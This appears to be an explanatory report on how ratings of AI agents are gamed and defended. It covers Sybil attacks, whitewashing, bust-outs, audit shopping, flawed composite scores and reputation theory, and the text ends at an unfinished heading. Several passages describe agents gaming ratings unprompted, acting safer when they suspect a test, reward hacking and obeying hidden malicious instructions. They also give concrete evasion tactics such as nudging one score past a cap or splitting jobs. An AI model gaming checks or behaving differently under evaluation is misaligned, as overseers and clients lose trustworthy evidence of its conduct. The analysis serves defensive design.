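# Rating AI agents when agents and operators try to game the ratings

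## How AI agents are rated and how ratings are gamed

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, calling tools or paying for services. In most current agents, a large language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and profits from its rating. Most people and programs that hire an unfamiliar agent have only a published rating to help them judge whether it is competent and honest.

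Suppose a company's purchasing program has $400 to spend on checking 2,000 supplier invoices against the matching contracts. It finds an agent it has never dealt with. The listing shows that the agent solved 91% of the tasks in a public test, has a score of 4.8 out of 5 from 300 clients, and holds a seven-month-old audit certificate. The program has to decide whether to give the agent the invoices and the money. The program is the relying party, meaning whoever uses a rating to decide whether to hire, install, pay or admit an agent.

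A relying party can be a person, but it is often another agent. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes how agents increasingly choose and pay providers without human review. It reports that x402, a protocol that lets software pay inside an ordinary web request, handled over 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026. Most of these purchases are far smaller than the invoice job. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a median x402 payment of one cent. Nobody will investigate a provider for a one-cent purchase, so relying parties share ratings that somebody else produced.

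### What each instrument observes

The 91% comes from an automated check, which is a test or scan that software runs on an agent, its code or its output without a human judging each case. Some checks only scan code for known bad patterns. Others set the agent tasks and count how many it solves. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) ranks expert adversarial review highest, then test execution, then code scanning, based on how much each reveals and how well it resists manipulation.

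An operator or a marketplace can repeat a check at every release if somebody pays for it. Scans are cheap, but task-based tests often aren't. Running one agent through eight benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) costs a median of roughly $800 in model fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass over a single software benchmark with an expensive model. Testers can save money by running only some of the tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) cut the cost of one run from $225 to $47 this way, and the estimated success rate was off by only 0.8 percentage points. However, a short list of tasks that never changes is easier to train for. The result also applies only to one configuration of the agent and to the kinds of task the testers thought to include, however long the list is.

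The 4.8 is a reputation score, a number that software computes from clients' opinions of an agent's past dealings or from automatic records of them, such as completed payments. Each opinion or record costs almost nothing to collect, and the score can change with every dealing, so it covers ordinary work that no tester would pay to watch. But it covers only what clients noticed. If the invoice agent missed one overcharge in twenty, most of its clients would never find out.

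Two agents with the same 4.8 rating can also differ greatly in how much evidence is behind it and how difficult their work was. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) calls the amount of evidence a reputation's maturity and separates it from the reputation's level. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

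The certificate records an audit, a deeper examination by a third party, made at intervals or at random. One example is the audit for AIUC-1, a certification for agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm, auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs written to make it misbehave). Sigman (2026), writing for the auditing firm Schellman in *What is AIUC-1?*, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks, including the time spent fixing gaps before the final audit. Both firms sell audits, so their accounts are better evidence of the procedure than of how well it finds problems. The full audit is repeated every year, with technical retests each quarter.

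Auditors can look inside an agent, whereas tests and scores mostly capture outward behaviour, but an audit covers only one moment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, the software around them and the way people use them keep changing. Their warning concerns audits of the leading AI developers, but it applies at least as strongly to a small operator who can swap one model for another in an afternoon. Audits also usually rely on logs, traces and self-reports that the agent, its provider or its host could have altered, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. Human review is also too expensive for small purchases. Even a light review of a single job by a paid evaluator can carry a minimum charge of $1.00, which Ramji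 and colleagues compare with the typical one-cent payment.

### Ways of gaming a rating

Gaming means raising a rating, or lowering a rival's, without a matching change in quality. The table shows the main methods, using the invoice agent as an example.

| Method | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | One party creates many identities that pass for independent ones | The operator opens 300 client accounts, and each gives the agent five stars |
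| Whitewashing | The operator drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one | After a run of complaints the agent reappears under another name |
| Collusion between rater and rated | A separate party gives a good rating in return for a favour | Two operators hire each other's agents for trivial jobs and swap top marks |
| Bust-out | The operator builds a good record with honest dealings, then cheats on a large one | After 200 good five-dollar jobs, the agent takes $400 and delivers nothing |
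| Post-approval change | The operator alters an agent or add-on after it has passed a check or audit | A week after the audit the operator switches to a cheaper, weaker model |
| Training to the test | The operator tunes the agent to tasks that are known in advance | The agent has learned the public test's invoices and fails on new layouts |
| Behaving differently when tested | The agent recognises a test and acts better in it than at work | The agent guards confidential prices in the test and leaks them on the job |
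| Shopping for a lenient rater | The operator picks whichever rater is likely to be easiest | Of three auditors, the operator hires the one that asks for the least evidence |
| Smearing a rival | False reports lower a competitor's rating | The operator hires a rival for small jobs and reports failures that never happened |

Most of these methods are older than AI agents. *Reputation-based Systems* (2007), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists 15 threats to reputation scores, starting with whitewashing and Sybil attacks. Which method works best depends on how the score treats praise and complaints, as *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, explains at length. If a score counts only complaints, a newcomer ranks level with an agent that has years of good work behind it, so an agent with a bad score can fully restore it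 by whitewashing. If the score also counts praise, an attacker must first earn or forge some, and the bust-out becomes attractive. A score that drops sharply after a few complaints punishes cheats quickly but also makes smearing easy.

One fix is to accept only grounded feedback, meaning feedback tied to a transaction that demonstrably took place. This stops reports about invented transactions, but colluders can still transact with each other and collect real receipts. Hoffman and colleagues also describe groups that split into two teams. The first team behaves well and props up the reputations of the second while it cheats, and then they swap roles. The researchers regarded a perfect defence against such coordinated attacks as an open problem.

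An operator can game an audit without fake clients by setting the terms of the engagement to its advantage. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that under AIUC-1 the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent and which tools the audit will cover. Auditing firms also compete for repeat business. This arrangement lets vendors look for a lenient auditor, though it doesn't prove that any AIUC-1 auditor has been lenient.

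Approved components can also become unsafe when they are updated. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which an attacker slips a routine-looking update into a tool that many agents already use. The tool still returns the data the agents expect, but with hidden instructions mixed in. Marketplaces for skills, which are installable packages of instructions for agents, face the same risk.

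### Gaming by the operator and gaming by the agent

In most of the table's examples, a human operator decides to cheat, but an agent can also game a score without being told to. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding measured success, and a system may find ways to score well that defeat the purpose of the measure. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent trying to raise its standing registers many identities that vouch for one another, a Sybil attack that no operator planned.

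The choice of defence depends on who is gaming the ratings. The threat of a fine or a forfeited deposit may stop an operator who weighs gains against losses. It doesn't directly deter an agent that games ratings without its operator's knowledge, but it gives the operator a reason to find out what the agent is doing.

Recognising tests is the clearest case of possible gaming by agents themselves, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, three open-weight models (which anyone can download) acted unsafely less often in episodes where their written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. One of them acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and 39% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion caused the difference, because a blatantly dangerous request may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. In at least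 one episode, a model noted that refusal might be the correct answer in a test but carried out the instruction anyway.

Written remarks also undercount how often models recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks and treats its count as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. This uncertainty alone can keep an evaluation from producing a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

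### When a defence holds

An attacker who spends enough can game almost any rating. Manipulation cost is the least an attacker must spend to move a rating by a given amount. A defence works if that cost exceeds what the move is worth to the attacker and honest newcomers can still join.

Forging a rating can cost far less than it earns. Zhang and colleagues report that in the ERC-8004 registry, a public list of agents kept on several blockchains, a single report with top marks is enough to lift the median rated agent past a trust threshold of 90. The fee for that report is typically $0.0027 to $0.055, depending on the chain. Even if the invoice agent needed 300 forged reports, the fees would come to $16.50 at the top of that range, against a $400 job. The gap widens as more parties rely on the rating, because the attacker pays for the forged reports once and can collect from each of them.

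For a bust-out the main cost is the future business that the attacker gives up. Gatta and colleagues build a full dynamic model of this choice. Stripped to its core, cheating pays when

G + R − K > H,

where G is the amount the operator can grab now, R the value of starting over with a damaged or blank record, K the direct cost of the restart, and H the value of carrying on honestly. Cheap identities lower K, and fast recovery of a good score raises R, so both make cheating more attractive. A better reputation has effects in both directions. It raises H, because more clients will come, but it also raises G, because clients entrust larger jobs to an agent with a good name. It follows that a high score on its own is weak evidence that the next, larger job is safe.

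The condition about newcomers rules out some simple solutions. A registry could demand a $10,000 deposit from every agent, or refuse to rate anyone with fewer than 1,000 dealings, but either rule would shut out honest entrants along with many attackers. A rating must also remain informative. Ramji and colleagues observe that giving everybody the same mark would prevent tampering but make the rating useless. Their design is much harder to game than a simple count of shared clients, but it leaves a new provider unrated until a client with the right connections has paid it. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits for newcomers, restricted trial work or demonstration tasks, but leave the right balance as an open question.

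Several kinds of evidence help show which defences work. Theory can show what a defence needs to work, but only under stated assumptions about what attackers know and want. There is also a long record of gaming, with real money at stake, at credit rating agencies, certificate authorities (which vouch for the identity of websites) and app stores. But these dealt mostly with companies and people whom a court or a platform could identify, and an agent's operator often can't be identified.

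Measurements of live agent markets, such as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of ERC-8004, show what participants do now. But researchers have to infer which accounts belong to the same party, so they will miss careful attackers and may accuse some innocent participants. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence of cause because they can switch a single defence on and off while everything else stays the same. However, the attackers in these experiments try only the strategies that the experimenters gave them or that turned up during the trial, while a real operator with money at stake can keep looking for others.

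## Designs that combine automated checks, reputation and audits

The purchasing program in the invoice example must base its decision on a test result, a client score and an audit certificate. The rule for combining them determines which ones an operator needs to fake. Most published designs are untested proposals, and in the tests researchers did run, the attackers mostly followed a fixed script.

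### Keeping different kinds of evidence apart

A single average doesn't show what an agent did or who checked it. Chishti and colleagues designed AgentReputation to preserve this information in marketplaces where agents do software work. Every checked job leaves a record with seven fields: the agent, the task, the verification regime, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an integrity field for later disputes, reversals or penalties. The regime specifies which properties were checked, how, and what counted as success. A client can then look up how many security audits an agent has passed under expert review.

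The strength field holds only a rank, with expert review at the top, and doesn't specify how much more one rank counts than another. The design weights records by strength when it computes a score, so a marketplace would have to choose the weights. If it counted an expert review as five and a passed test as one, passing six easy tests would outweigh the review. Chishti and colleagues leave how to measure strength as an open problem.

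The design also keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. In the paper's example, agent alpha has done 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, according to automated tests. Agent beta has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success, but it has also done 30 security audits, 85% of which expert reviewers judged successful. If a marketplace combined all types of work into one success rate, alpha would rank higher, with about 92% over about 500 jobs compared with beta's roughly 87% over 80.

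Suppose a client wants an audit of a financial program that controls $10 million, with expert review of the result. Alpha's debugging card doesn't count for this job, and its security card holds only ten jobs, all checked only by automated scanners. The policy engine, the component that turns cards into decisions, therefore ranks beta above alpha and requires a standard deposit from beta. The engine can reject alpha or require a larger deposit from it, but alpha can still build a security record on smaller jobs that experts review.

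Beta is the sensible choice, but the evidence for it is thin. An observed success rate of 85% over 30 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 94%. None of the seven fields is reserved for the value of a job. If beta's 30 audits all concerned small programs, they are weak evidence of what its operator will do with access to $10 million, which is the situation a bust-out requires. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the design. They recognise that agents and verifiers could collude, and suggest assigning verifiers at random and having independent parties cross-check important jobs.

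Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose replacing an agent's single score with a portfolio of signed credentials. When a client accepts a piece of work, it signs a receipt stating that the agent completed the task to a given specification on a given date. A client who needs legal documents translated can then search for agents with a credential for that skill from an issuer the client respects. They distinguish reputation, which is the public record, from trust, which is the private threshold each client sets for a particular job.

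A signature proves who issued a credential and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the work was good. Colluding operators can sign for each other, so a relying party's protection comes from choosing which issuers to accept. The best target for someone gaming the ratings is therefore an issuer that many relying parties accept. The same problem arises when agents subcontract. If A hires B and B hires C, A usually sees only B's signed report on C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a third-party audit to certify B's monitoring of C. Their paper presents a framework without experiments, though it lists Sybil attacks, collusion and false reports against competitors among the threats.

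### Adding scores up, with and without a cap

Cards and credentials still leave the relying party to weigh many pieces of evidence. Adding them up is simpler, and the arithmetic of one recent design shows what can go wrong. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, describe software that reads the step-by-step record of an agent's run and scores ten aspects of it from 0 to 100. (Despite the name, it is an automated check in the sense used here, with a language model as judge for some of the scores.) The total is a weighted sum with these default weights:

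| Module | Weight |
|---|---|
| Instruction integrity, tool correctness | 0.15 each |
| Planner, tool selection, tool invocation, alignment | 0.10 each |
| Memory, tool faithfulness, security | 0.08 each |
| Execution integrity | 0.06 |

Take an agent that scores 95 on nine modules and 20 on security. Its weighted sum is

0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 20 = 87.4 + 1.6 = 89.0.

An agent that scores 95 on everything gets 95 overall, so a near-total security failure lowers the overall score by six points. Even with a security score of zero, an agent with 95 on everything else would get 87.4.

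Nag and colleagues added a cap to prevent this problem. If security, tool faithfulness (whether the answer matches what the tools returned) or execution integrity (whether the run kept to its expected course) scores 29.9 or less, the total can't exceed 30. The example agent's total therefore drops from 89 to 30.

The cap helps, but a low instruction integrity score doesn't trigger it, even though a score near zero means that a malicious instruction took over the agent. An agent with 0 on that module and 95 on the rest still gets 80.75. The cap also makes the total jump from 30 to 89.8 when security rises from 20 to 30. The security score is itself a weighted average over six types of attack. An agent that resists jailbreaks and direct prompt injection perfectly but fails completely against the other four types scores 35 on security, which avoids the cap and gives a total of 90.2.

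Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. Nag and colleagues ran five models through nine tasks, once each. GPT-5's score was capped at 30 on two of the tasks, but its mean was still 80.6. On an email task with hidden instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 received a total score of 91 and the label "Unsafe_Compliance", which means that the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. Either the label or the score must be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all 45 runs, and it ranked first. The tests included attacks on the agents, but no operator tried to raise its own agent's score, so the results are no evidence that the composite resists gaming.

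A similar weakness appears in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which presents a scoring tool for skills. The default weights are 0.3 for the publisher's verified identity, 0.3 for a code scan, 0.2 for community use and 0.2 for the security history. A skill that scores zero on the scan but gets full marks elsewhere receives 0.70. That score qualifies it as "community verified", the minimum level for production use in the paper's example company policy. The tool then multiplies a skill's score by that of its weakest dependency, so the same skill falls to 0.35 if that dependency is rated 0.5. The paper also includes a proof that positive evidence never lowers a score, which is reassuring for honest publishers but applies equally to forged evidence.

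*Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a stricter formula for grading agents' runs:

total = min(lowest critical score, weighted average).

If security is one of the critical scores, the agent with 95s and a 20 gets a total of 20. Raising its security score to 35 raises the total to 35, so there is no threshold to exploit where a small improvement makes the total jump. However, one badly measured critical score can give a good agent a low total.

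### Gates, and checks that grow with the risk

Some designs use a series of gates instead of a total score. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, proposes four levels of access. At the first level, an agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second it may read the instructions, and at the third it may run the skill under supervision or in a restricted environment. A skill reaches the fourth level after repeated reliable use, and a single safety violation demotes it. Even the first gate needs protection, because the description can contain text that tricks the agent into loading the rest of the skill.

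Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, put a check at the entrance and a reputation score behind it. Their system runs each submitted skill in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and compares its performance with what the submitter claimed. The result also feeds a running score for the submitter:

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × result,

where ρ sets how much the past counts. If ρ is 0.9, a submitter with a perfect score who sends in a worthless skill falls only to 0.9. The entrance check therefore has to stop the bad skill, because the running score barely reacts to it. A submitter whose score sinks far enough can lose its registration or its deposit.

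In a test with 50 AI models, the sandbox accepted all 40 honest ones and caught all 10 that the researchers had doctored, for example with false accuracy figures or poisoned weights. Ten is a small sample, and a check that misses a quarter of such submissions would still catch all 10 about one time in eighteen. The doctored models were also fixed in advance, whereas a real operator can revise a rejected submission and try again. Training on the test set is an obvious way to cheat, since the sandbox measures performance on the test set that the submitter declares. Results were weaker for 171 skills from ClawHub, a skill marketplace, where precision and recall were both about 50% on features that describe how a skill behaves when it runs.

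Each additional check also wrongly fails some honest agents. If four independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of them, only about 81% pass all four. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applied four checks to 84 recorded benchmark passes, and only 19 cleared all four, though many of the other 65 deserved to fail.

Running every check on every agent would cost more than most small purchases are worth, so the policy engine in AgentReputation adjusts the checking to the risk of the job and the uncertainty of the agent's record. It also controls which data and tools an agent can reach, and increases the checking after an integrity violation. The ERC-8004 standard, which has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation, is based on the same idea that higher stakes should require stronger proof.

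Tomašev and colleagues propose a more detailed version, in which an agent with a weak record faces limits on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, and the limits loosen as the record grows. An agent can get standing permissions for routine, reversible work if it has a certificate or a good enough reputation. For dangerous work, it gets access only for the duration of the task, and a human may have to approve that access. If the agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system immediately cancels its permissions, including those it has passed on to subcontractors.

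Relying parties that are themselves agents may relax their checking without any such policy. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the four more capable models checked a consistently reliable partner about 60 to 85% less than a partner without a history. After a failure, they checked more again. The agent that checked constantly and never came to trust its partners lost every scenario with adversity, almost always because of a penalty for indecision, so that result depends on how heavily the game punished delay. Relaxed checking saves money but also makes a bust-out easier. A marketplace can reduce that risk by checking larger jobs more, however good the agent's record is.

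### What a gamer has to beat

The four ways of combining evidence fail at different points:

| Rule | What a gamer has to beat | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The components that give the most points for the least money | Neglect security and polish the easy modules |
| Minimum or veto | The critical component that the agent would honestly fail | Lift that one score just over the line |
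| Sequence of gates | Each gate, but only at the time of the check | Pass with a good agent, then change it |
| Escalation by risk | The estimate of risk | Split a large job, or stay clean until a large one comes |

Suppose it costs an operator $16.50 to forge the client ratings, $200 to train the agent to the test and $5,000 to get past an auditor. (The first figure comes from the fees for 300 forged reports; the other two are invented.) If a weighted sum lets an agent qualify on ratings and test results alone, the operator pays $216.50 and makes a profit on the first $400 job. If all three components have a veto, gaming is still possible, but the operator pays $5,216.50 and needs 14 such jobs to make a profit.

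This comparison assumes an agent that would fail all three if its operator didn't cheat. An operator planning a bust-out may have an excellent agent that passes the test and the audit and earns its ratings fairly, so the operator has nothing to forge. Combining measures of past competence won't stop that operator unless the design also includes a component that applies to the next job, such as a limit on its value, a check before payment or a deposit. Vetoes also make smearing more profitable, because a false complaint that would take a few points off a rival under a weighted sum may remove the rival from the market under a veto.

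Escalation has the least obvious weak point, which is that operators can split large jobs to avoid review. If expert review starts at $100, an operator can persuade a client to divide the $400 invoice job into five $80 jobs, none of which triggers a review. The marketplace can respond by applying the threshold to the total value of an agent's open jobs. But the operator then has a reason to spread the work over several identities, so the rule works only as well as the marketplace can link them.

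### Deposits

A deposit makes up for some of what the scores miss by putting money at risk on the next job. In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, the agent pays a deposit into escrow (an account that neither side controls) before it starts. The system treats the job as successful unless the client objects within a set period and puts up a matching sum. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the agent can lose its deposit. An error found after the deadline still hurts the agent's reputation, but the deposit is no longer at risk.

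A deposit also discourages whitewashing, because an operator who abandons a bad name for a new one doesn't recover the forfeited money. But a deposit deters less when cheating is less likely to be caught. If a cheat loses a $400 deposit one time in four, the expected loss is $100, which is little deterrent when the job is worth $400. A client who never notices a failure won't object, so the operator gets the full deposit back. Deposits therefore depend on checks and audits to find failures that clients miss.

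The matching sum makes false complaints more expensive, but it may also discourage honest clients with small claims. The deposit also burdens honest operators, who have to tie up money and can lose it through a mistaken ruling. Most of this burden would fall on newcomers under the larger deposits that Chishti and colleagues suggest for them. Neither paper contains a formula for the size of the deposit.

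### Newcomers without a record

A cheat who can easily get a new identity can return to being treated as a newcomer, so the starting score limits how much punishment can hurt. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system that guards a memory shared by several agents, starts every agent at full trust, 1.0, and blocks it from writing or deleting if its score falls below 0.3. Each piece of flagged content lowers the score by at most 0.03, and the penalty shrinks as an agent's history grows. By that formula, a new agent would lose access only after writing 27 flagged items in a row, and an agent still at 1.0 after 1,000 earlier signals would lose it only after about 290. This may be acceptable among agents with one owner, but in an open market a blocked agent could return under another name with full trust.

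*SoK* starts untrusted skills in the bottom tier, so a publisher gains little by dropping a demoted skill and entering it again. The limits that Tomašev and colleagues place on agents with weak records have a similar effect, since newcomers can earn money from small jobs but can't steal much. The scoring tool in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, however, can give a new skill with no users a score of 0.80, above the threshold for the top level, if its publisher has a verified identity, the scan is clean and an empty history counts as a clean one. Protection against re-entry then depends almost entirely on how hard it is to get a verified identity.

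*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would require every agent to be linked to its owner's verified legal identity before it can trade. This would make whitewashing much harder and give courts somebody to pursue. It would also exclude operators who can't or won't identify themselves, and a determined cheat may still be able to use a shell company or a borrowed name.

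## Theory of reputation when new identities are cheap

A market that doesn't verify who owns each agent has to infer from the agents' behaviour whether two names belong to different operators. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that an attacker can always defeat this inference in a large open network, except under assumptions that no real network meets. Other theorems show how much a reputation score can still achieve when operators create and abandon names at will.

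### How one operator passes for many

In Douceur's model, computers know each other only through the messages they exchange. A registry in that position has two ways to check that 500 applicants are 500 separate parties. It can set tasks that a single party couldn't complete, or it can let existing members vouch for new ones.

When a registry requires a task for each new identity, an attacker can still create identities in proportion to its resources. If a computing puzzle is easy enough for an operator with one laptop, an operator who rents the power of 500 laptops can enter 500 agents. Even this limit holds only if the registry tests all applicants at the same time. If it tests them as they arrive, one laptop can solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another.

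If a registry admits any agent that ten members vouch for, an operator who controls ten members can admit as many fakes as it likes. Attackers can also exploit poor coordination among honest members. If 100 honest members run their tests at different times, an operator with one laptop can show a different identity to each group of ten and get ten identities accepted.

A trusted authority that gives each party one identity would prevent these problems. Some systems rely on such an authority without naming it, for instance when they identify machines by internet address or by a key built into the hardware, and their security then depends on rules that someone else sets. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses. A proposed change to the addressing system would have removed much of the central allocation the network relied on.

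The theorem doesn't show how an authority could stop anyone from getting two identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this requires a manual or in-person process in practice, which may be slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### What a bad record can cost

An operator can always drop a bad name, so a bad record never costs more than starting over. The earlier condition for a profitable bust-out, G + R − K > H, makes this clear when rearranged:

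G > K + (H − R).

The right-hand side is the largest penalty that reputation can impose. K is the price of a new name, and H − R is the income an operator loses while it rebuilds its standing. If names are almost free, the market has to make H − R large by treating newcomers worse than established agents.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much worse off players are when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, each player is matched with a random partner in every period. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done. A fixed share of players leaves each period and is replaced by newcomers.

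With permanent names, players could cheat anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period, and almost everyone would cooperate. With free names, a player who cheats can come back as a newcomer. Players can still sustain cooperation through dues, meaning that newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. When a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. When a quarter leave, it falls to about 0.86, so dues reduce payoffs more in a market with high turnover.

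Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and re-enter. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established players, who then receive at least part of what the newcomers lose. Punishing newcomers only when somebody cheated in the previous period would rarely spare them, because if 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, almost every period contains a mistake.

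The same argument implies that restricting newcomers to small jobs wastes more than making them charge less. But the model assumes the same stakes in every meeting, so it leaves out the main benefit of small jobs, which is that they limit how much a thief can take.

The dues that newcomers pay can be small in practice. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) cites a randomised field experiment on eBay in which an established seller earned 8.1% more under its usual name than under new ones. On a $5 job, that premium is about 40 cents. An operator who stole $400 and returned under a new name would have to do nearly 1,000 such jobs at newcomer prices before losing that much to the discount.

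A market can charge an entry fee instead, and then trust newcomers from the start. Unlike a deposit, a fee doesn't require anyone to judge whether an agent misbehaved. But a fee high enough to deter rich operators from cheating may exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players expect to stay for ten periods, and the rich feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as the poor. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the rich. The poor expect to earn no more than about 10 in total, so they stay out.

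Their preferred solution is an intermediary that gives each person a single pseudonym per market, which the person can't replace. The intermediary checks who the applicant is but signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Players can then distrust everyone who lacks such a pseudonym, and cooperation recovers fully without anyone publishing a legal name. For agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, since one operator can run thousands of agents. This solution also reintroduces the trusted authority that is necessary under Douceur's theorem.

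### Scores that treat all identities alike

In a Sybil attack, an operator uses many names at once, rather than one after another as in whitewashing. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no rule can withstand Sybil attacks if it computes a single public score for each agent from the pattern of ratings alone and gives no particular name special treatment. The only exception is a rule that gives everyone the same score. Tang sets out the argument.

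The proof works by copying the network. Suppose an agent is ranked below the top. Its operator creates a fake counterpart for every other agent in the market and has the fakes rate each other and the operator's agent exactly as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves joined at the operator's agent. Because the rule uses only the pattern of ratings, the operator's copy of the top agent must score as high as the original.

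Operators rarely need to copy a whole market. PageRank, the rule Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, scores a page by how often a random surfer who follows links would visit it. In a three-agent example that Tang works through, one agent raises its score from 0.21 to 0.41 by adding a single fake agent, exchanging links with it and dropping its link to the others.

The theorem doesn't apply if each relying party computes its own scores, starting from the agents it has dealt with. The operator can still build the copy, but every path from the relying party to the copy runs through the operator's real agent.

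Two simple rules of this kind are maximum flow and shortest path. Maximum flow treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the strength of the rating. An agent's score is the most that could flow from the relying party to the agent. Shortest path counts the steps from the relying party to the agent, and fewer steps mean a higher score. Under both rules, an agent can't raise its own score by creating fake identities or changing its ratings of others, because any path from the relying party that uses a link the agent adds or changes must already have passed through the agent.

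An agent may still overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose a relying party has a link of capacity 3 to agent B and one of capacity 2 to agent C, and B has a link of capacity 3 to C. Under maximum flow, B scores 3 and C scores 5. If B withdraws its rating of C, C drops to 2 and B ranks first. This doesn't work under shortest path, because B can only lengthen routes that pass through B, and any agent that depends on such a route is already further from the relying party than B is.

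The table shows which kinds of manipulation each rule resists, according to Tang. Hitting time is the chance that a random walk from a set of trusted starting points reaches an agent before restarting.

| Rule | Can an agent raise its own score? | Can it overtake a higher-ranked rival? |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Yes | Yes |
| Hitting time | No | Yes, unless the rival scores at least twice as high |
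| Maximum flow | No | Yes, by withdrawing support from the rival |
| Shortest path | No | No |

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that maximum flow also protects rank. They reach a different result because they assume that some outside mechanism guarantees honest reports. Their attacker can add fakes but can't withdraw a true rating, so B couldn't use its trick. On a ledger of payments, for example, B couldn't erase a past payment to C, though it could avoid paying C in future.

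Shortest path resists the most manipulation but uses little of the evidence. An agent gets the same score whether one of the relying party's contacts recommends it or all of them do. Maximum flow uses more of the evidence, and it suits payments because the amount paid is a natural capacity.

### The cut bound on a payment graph

A link connects a client and a provider if one has paid the other. The link's capacity equals the total paid, and flow can pass along it in either direction. For example, relying party A has paid provider P $40, and another client, B, has paid P $30. A is now considering T, a provider that neither A nor B has used.

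T's operator creates 1,000 fake buyers. Each pays T a few dollars, and the operator sends the money back for the next round. T's customer count rises to 1,000, and the operator has spent only transaction fees.

Now draw a boundary around T and its fake buyers. Anything that flows from A to T has to cross the boundary, and no link carries more than its capacity. Therefore

score of T ≤ total capacity of the links that cross the boundary.

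The same holds for every boundary with A on one side and T on the other, so mathematicians call it a cut bound. None of the fake buyers has dealt with anyone outside, so the total and T's score are both zero.

T's score can rise only if somebody pays across the boundary. If one fake buyer spends $5 with P, up to 5 units can flow from A through P and the fake buyer to T. Five fake buyers who spend $1 each with P produce the same 5 units, so the number of fakes no longer matters. Spending more than $40 with P adds nothing, because A's link to P can't carry more. Payments from honest clients also raise T's score, so if B pays T $12, the score rises by up to 12.

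In Tang's model, an attacker can't create a link to itself from an honest agent. Here T's operator can buy one, so the bound puts a price on manipulation but doesn't prevent it. The net cost may be below $5, because the operator also receives P's service and may be able to use or resell it. The capacities must also depend on the amounts paid. If every payment counted as one unit, a one-cent purchase from P would count as much as a $40 one.

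*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) uses a flow rule to count votes. Its system limits an attacker's bogus votes to the number of trust links between real users and the attacker's identities. AgentValve and Anduin apply flow bounds to payments between agents.

The bound applies to each agent separately, so Stannat and colleagues examine what happens when one operator uses many. After spending $5 with P, T's operator can connect 1,000 fake providers to the same fake buyer, and each gets a score of 5. If A hires any provider that scores at least 5, the operator can cheat A once under each name. An earlier proof by Seuken and Parkes treated an attack like this as free. Stannat and colleagues note that the operator did some real work to earn the first link, but they show that its gain can still grow without limit while that work stays fixed.

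One remedy is to make fake identities connected to the same agent share a single score, so that their total can't exceed what one of them would get alone. Many rules that use random walks work this way. However, honest agents who share a client also have to split the score, so some of them get less than they deserve for their work.

### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

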